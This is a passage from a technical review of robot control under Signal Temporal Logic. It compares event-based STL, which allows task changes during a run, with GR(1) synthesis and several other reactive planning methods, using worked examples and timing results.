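In 2022 a user who received a warning could not do much about it, since the task was fixed before the run. In *Online Modifications*, a preprint from 2023, Gundana and Kress-Gazit let the user change the task while the robots carry it out. Gundana and Kress-Gazit published the journal version in 2024. The user can make four kinds of change, in any combination:

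- **A new time window**, such as 15 seconds instead of 7. The automaton stays the same, and the program only updates the interval it has stored for the predicate.
- **A new predicate**, such as a different target. Again the automaton stays the same, and the program replaces the predicate function and its barrier function.
- **An extra task joined by "and".** The program builds an automaton for the new task and intersects it with each automaton already in use. A state of the intersection records a state of each automaton, plus a counter that makes sure both keep visiting their accepting states.
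- **An alternative task joined by "or".** The program builds an automaton for the alternative and adds it to a list. At each step it scores every automaton on the list and follows the best.

A new target has no effect if it comes too late. For example, if a robot had to visit a room between 5 and 15 seconds and has already done so, no remaining transition needs that predicate. The program detects this, tells the user that the change is no longer relevant, and suggests adding the new visit with "and".

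The algorithm as printed starts the automaton for each added alternative in its initial state. If an alarm started and ended before the automaton was added, the automaton has no record of it and requires no response, so the robot could switch to the alternative and ignore the alarm. The paper doesn't discuss this case.

With several automata on the list, the program can either commit to the best one or choose again at every step. Committing saves computation, but the chosen option may later become impossible. Choosing again adapts to changes but can cause "chattering", where the robot keeps switching between options. Gundana and Kress-Gazit choose again at every step and leave a proper comparison to future work. For a single fixed goal, the spare-time formula works against chattering. If a robot drives straight toward depot 1 at top speed, its spare time for depot 1 stays constant because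 each second of driving shortens the remaining drive by a second. If depot 2 is directly behind it, the spare time for depot 2 falls by 2 seconds every second.

*Risk-Aware MPC for Stochastic Systems with Runtime Temporal Logics* (2024) presents a form of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly replans a stretch of the path ahead. The method covers linear systems with random disturbances. It checks whether a new STL task is feasible before accepting it, and guarantees a set probability of completing the new task without giving up the tasks it accepted earlier. Gundana and Kress-Gazit instead put a new task into effect first and warn the user if it may fail.

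### Pick and place with the Stretch

The tests of online modification used a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with a gripper on an arm that extends from its side. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, the objects and the places where it had to deliver them, which the paper calls depots. The original task had five rules:

1. When the user gives the "pick" signal, come within 1 unit of the object within 30 seconds.
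2. Whenever the robot is that close, line up with the object within 15 seconds.
3. When the robot is close and lined up, bring the gripper to the object within 10 seconds, then close it between 10 and 15 seconds.
4. When the gripper is closed, keep it closed until the robot is at the depot with its arm pulled in, within 25 seconds.
5. When the robot is near the depot, line up and extend the arm within 20 seconds, then open the gripper between 20 and 25 seconds.

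The first rule starts with an outside event, and the other four start with a condition on the robot, so each step of the job triggers the next. The 2021 grammar has a form for such rules, G(φ ⇒ Ψ), but the grammars in the two later papers omit it. The omission is probably a mistake, because the tests depend on this form.

Preparing the original task took 3.74 seconds, and an average step took 0.14 seconds. Gundana and Kress-Gazit then tried each kind of change:

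| Change during the run | Time to make the change (s) |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds instead of 30 to reach the object | 0.005 |
| A different object, and the arm pulled in further while driving | 0.009 |
| "And" avoid two traffic cones for 100 seconds | 0.23 |
| "Or" deliver to a second depot | about 3.75 |

The first change followed a pre-failure warning. The robot had started too far from the object to finish in time, so it was given 15 more seconds and completed the task. In the last test, people moved the depots during the run, and the program chose between them based on their positions and the time left. Scoring a second automaton raised the average time per step from 0.14 to 0.16 seconds.

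The figures for "and" are lower than those for "or" in the table because the added task was smaller. Avoiding two cones is a short formula, while the second depot required a full copy of all five rules. "And" can also produce a large automaton, because an intersection can have up to three times the product of the two automata's numbers of states. Joining the 17-state restaurant automaton to the 3-state alarm automaton could produce as many as 153 states.

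The program handles a new deadline or target in milliseconds because it keeps its existing automaton. A new formula changes the logic, so the program has to translate it into an automaton, which can be very large, and then read all its transitions. GR(1) synthesis avoids this work because, as Tumova and colleagues note, it does not construct a Büchi automaton.

For large additions, Gundana and Kress-Gazit accept that the robot may have to pause while the computer works. They suggest building automata in advance for changes that a user is likely to make. In the depot test, the program could have avoided most of the 3.75 seconds without building anything in advance, because the second depot changed only the predicates and the new automaton was identical to the one the program already had.

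## What is guaranteed when events can come at any time

Event-based STL handles real-time tasks but gives a weaker guarantee than Kress-Gazit's GR(1) work. In both, an engineer writes rules that link the robot's behavior to what it senses, and the user gets feedback when a task may be impossible. Before the robot moves, GR(1) synthesis either finds a strategy that satisfies the task in every environment the assumptions allow or reports that none exists. Event-based STL does not use GR(1) synthesis; its program chooses a path through an automaton as if the current events will last, and chooses again when they change.

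In their June 2026 survey, Tumova and colleagues list the 2021 paper on Event-based STL among methods that use an automaton "to complement or guide" the control of a continuous system, rather than grouping it with GR(1).

### What each language can express

GR(1) and Event-based STL can each express things the other cannot. GR(1) has no deadlines, and Event-based STL cannot express assumptions about the environment, because an event can only appear as the trigger for something the robot must do. In the GR(1) ambulance task, for example, the engineers assumed that a call for help stays on until the vehicle arrives, which Event-based STL cannot express.

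Assumptions can make an impossible task possible. Suppose the robot must be in room A while alarm A sounds and in room B while alarm B sounds. It can't obey both rules if the alarms sound together. In GR(1), an engineer can add the assumption that they never do, and synthesis may then succeed. In Event-based STL the engineer can't add this assumption, so the check before the run would report a possible conflict even if the alarms could never sound together.

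### A robot six units from the alarm

The following calculation uses only the alarm task and a top speed, and does not appear in any of the three papers on Event-based STL. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 units per second can cover at most 5 units in 10 seconds, so it can reach the disc of radius 1 around (5, 5) in time only if it is within 6 units of (5, 5) when the alarm sounds. If the alarm can sound at any time, a winning strategy must always keep the robot within that distance. Event-based STL activates the deadline only when the alarm sounds, so until then the rest of the task determines where the robot goes.

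The task also includes a delivery. The robot starts at (5, 10), 5 units from the center of the disc, and has 60 seconds to come within 1 unit of either of two depots.

| | Depot 1 at (5, 13) | Depot 2 at (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from the start | 4 s | 16 s |
| Time to spare before the 60-second deadline | 56 s | 44 s |
| Drive from the depot to the alarm disc | 12 s | 4 s |

Under the 2022 rule, the program picks depot 1 because that leaves the robot more time to spare. After 2 seconds, the robot passes the 6-unit limit. If the alarm sounds while the robot is at the depot, it will reach the disc 2 seconds late even at top speed. The task doesn't require the robot to return before the alarm, so this can happen for as long as it waits there.

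Yet this task has a winning strategy. The robot can drive straight to depot 2, passing through the alarm disc from 8 to 12 seconds, then return to the disc at 20 seconds and stay there. It is never away from the disc for more than 8 seconds, so it answers every alarm in time, even if it can't detect the alarm.

The 2022 version can warn the user that the robot would be too late if the alarm sounded now. But the warning doesn't change the route, because the score that ranks the depots doesn't account for an alarm that hasn't sounded.

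Standard GR(1) synthesis would not solve this problem either, because it has no clock. The robot can "eventually" answer the alarm from either depot, so both look equally good. To find the safe route, a synthesis method would have to include time in the game.

### What "sound" can mean here

In 2021, Gundana and Kress-Gazit said that they could not guarantee anything before a run. In 2022, they explained that the method is "sound, but not complete" because the robots may fail a task they could have completed if the program had ranked its options differently, as with the delivery robot. In the 2024 paper, they add that they cannot guarantee completion in an adversarial environment, where events may come at the worst possible moments. This applies whether the program commits to one alternative or chooses again at every step.

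For GR(1), "sound" means that the strategy satisfies the task over the whole run, including events that haven't happened yet. It can't mean that for Event-based STL, because the delivery robot can violate its task even though it follows every command correctly.

The method gives a narrower guarantee. The program returns one input at a time, and as long as the optimisation has a solution at every step, the robot stays in the active safe sets and so meets the deadlines that have already started. The guarantee does not cover events that have yet to occur. It also depends on barrier functions that match the formula, which the printed template does not always provide.

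The methods also differ in what a user can conclude from a failure. If GR(1) synthesis finds a task unrealizable, no strategy can guarantee the task under the stated assumptions. The optimisation in Event-based STL may have no solution even when the task is easy, as happened with the robot midway between two discs. The program may also start a task that no strategy could guarantee to complete.

### What the authors get in exchange

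Gundana and Kress-Gazit gave up the stronger guarantee to gain speed and handle long tasks. They acknowledge that methods that optimise a whole stretch of path can give guarantees, but only for a finite horizon and with known bounds on the signals the robot doesn't control. With barrier functions, a rule that never expires, such as "never collide", takes no more computation per step than one that lasts a minute.

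They support the claimed difference in computation with an estimate of 7,150 constraints for the restaurant task, but the number of constraints is a poor guide to solving time, which also depends on the solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, November 2026) compared two mixed-integer solvers on the same 720 random planning problems. The open-source solver SCIP ran out of time on 249 problems, and the commercial solver Gurobi ran out on 25.

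Smith and Leahy's method uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. They represent the map as a graph with travel times. For each robot and each time step, a variable records which node the robot is at, or that it is between nodes. A single movement rule requires a robot that leaves a node to be in transit for exactly the travel time and then arrive at another node. The solver searches for the positions that satisfy the STL formula with the highest robustness.

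The SMT solver timed out on 41 of the 720 problems. It was 50 to 96 percent faster than SCIP, depending on the number of robots and the horizon. Gurobi was still faster, though its lead shrank for long tasks with few robots. The SMT method was best at replanning. When Smith and Leahy removed a connection that the planned route used, most new plans took less than half as long to compute as the original.

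Their tasks contain no uncontrolled events. A user could ask for a new plan when an alarm sounds, which would be reasonable if the alarm leaves enough time. This would not help the delivery robot at depot 1, because by then no plan would work.

Tumova and colleagues note that synthesis for STL is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a suitable controller exists. No method can therefore be complete for every STL task. The mixed-integer methods avoid this problem by fixing a horizon and dividing it into steps, and GR(1) avoids it by working with a finite number of states.

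### Other methods that respond to events

*Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2021), published in the same year as Event-based STL, is the closest work to GR(1) synthesis with deadlines. It adds "uncontrollable propositions", which are the same as environment events, to STL. Lindemann and Dimarogonas had already worked on barrier functions and Pappas on GR(1), the two halves of the problem.

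In their main example, a robot has to reach one region within 5 time units. If a person has asked for help at any moment in the last time unit, it must also reach a second region within 3 time units. The robot knows the regions' positions only as probability distributions, so it must reach each region with a probability of at least 0.8. The language can also refer to the past, which Event-based STL can't do.

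To check such a task, their algorithm first replaces each condition on the robot with a proposition. It then translates the formula into a timed signal transducer, an automaton with clocks. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm groups these values into finitely many regions. It can then solve a game on those regions to find states from which the system can win whatever values the uncontrollable propositions take.

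This game accounts for events that haven't happened yet, but its first stage uses only the formula, so it does not reflect that depot 1 is too far from the alarm. A second stage adds the robot's motion, using existing feedback controllers to describe which moves the robot can make and how long they take. It then combines the game with graph search and replanning. The drawback is that the number of regions in the automaton can grow exponentially with the number of clocks.

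Lindemann and colleagues say that earlier work on STL with random events tested its control strategy empirically but offered no formal guarantees. They don't name the work in the text, but the description fits the 2021 paper by Gundana and Kress-Gazit.

In *Reactive Temporal Logic-based Planning and Control for Interactive Robotic Tasks*, Nawaz, Peng and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same components as Event-based STL: discrete events, a Büchi automaton and time-varying barrier functions. Their robot arm wipes the left or right side of a whiteboard when the user asks, removes a blue stain within 5 seconds of seeing it, and picks the eraser back up if someone makes the arm drop it.

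One difference is that a proposition in Event-based STL is a single condition, such as "within 1 unit of (5, 5)", and the program stores the deadline separately. In the whiteboard task, a proposition can be a whole behavior, including its deadline, such as "wipe the stain within 5 seconds". Nawaz and colleagues assume that the robot can always carry out such a behavior if it uses the right motion planner. For the alarm task, this would mean assuming that the robot is always within 6 units of (5, 5), but the delivery robot is not always that close. The assumption is more reasonable for an arm in front of a whiteboard, because everything is within reach.

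Their planner chooses a behavior 200 times a second, and a separate optimisation updates the motion 1,000 times a second. The Stretch ran at about 7 steps a second with Event-based STL, but on a different task and computer, so these speeds don't show which method is faster.

### Methods for moving agents and disturbances

Other research on "reactive" STL deals with people, vehicles or disturbances that push the robot, and its formulas contain no discrete events. An early method, published by Raman and colleagues in 2015, alternates between two searches. The first finds a plan for the robot, and the second looks for behavior of the environment that would make the plan fail. If it finds any, the next plan must handle that behavior too. For example, if the robot plans to cross a corridor and the second search finds that a pedestrian could walk into the robot, the next plan might have the robot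 wait or take another route.

Unlike Event-based STL, this method anticipates trouble, but it requires bounds on what the environment can do. Smith and Leahy note that it also gives up the completeness of a single mixed-integer optimisation. According to Lindemann and colleagues, it handles only tasks of limited length, and the formula can't refer to the environment directly. An engineer therefore couldn't write "if the alarm sounds" in the formula.

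In *Approximation-Free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Spatiotemporal Tubes*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) compute, before the run, a tube through space and time such that any path inside it satisfies the formula. A simple control law then keeps the robot in the tube despite bounded disturbances, even if the robot's exact dynamics are unknown. They point out that barrier methods cover only restricted parts of STL, whereas theirs covers general formulas. However, the tube fixes the schedule in advance, so the method cannot accommodate an alarm at an unknown time. The control law also has no limit on its input, and the 6-unit calculation concerns such a limit.

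Preparing for the worst case can make a robot too cautious. If a person might stand in a doorway forever, a robot that must get through has no guaranteed plan, even though most people in doorways are just passing through. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the other agent its own STL task. The robot commits to a complete sequence of inputs, and the other agent sees it and responds with any sequence that achieves its task. The robot's plan has to work for all of these responses.

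A successful plan can be cooperative, where the other agent can still reach its goal, or antagonistic, where the robot makes that goal impossible. In the antagonistic case, Cui and colleagues assume that the other agent then does nothing. Their method finds plans by mixed-integer optimisation with a search for counterexamples, and they prove that it is sound.

The robot has to know the other agent's goal and doesn't change its own plan during the run. This could work for two delivery robots whose operators tell each other the robots' tasks, but not for an alarm, which has no goal that the robot could use to predict when it will sound.
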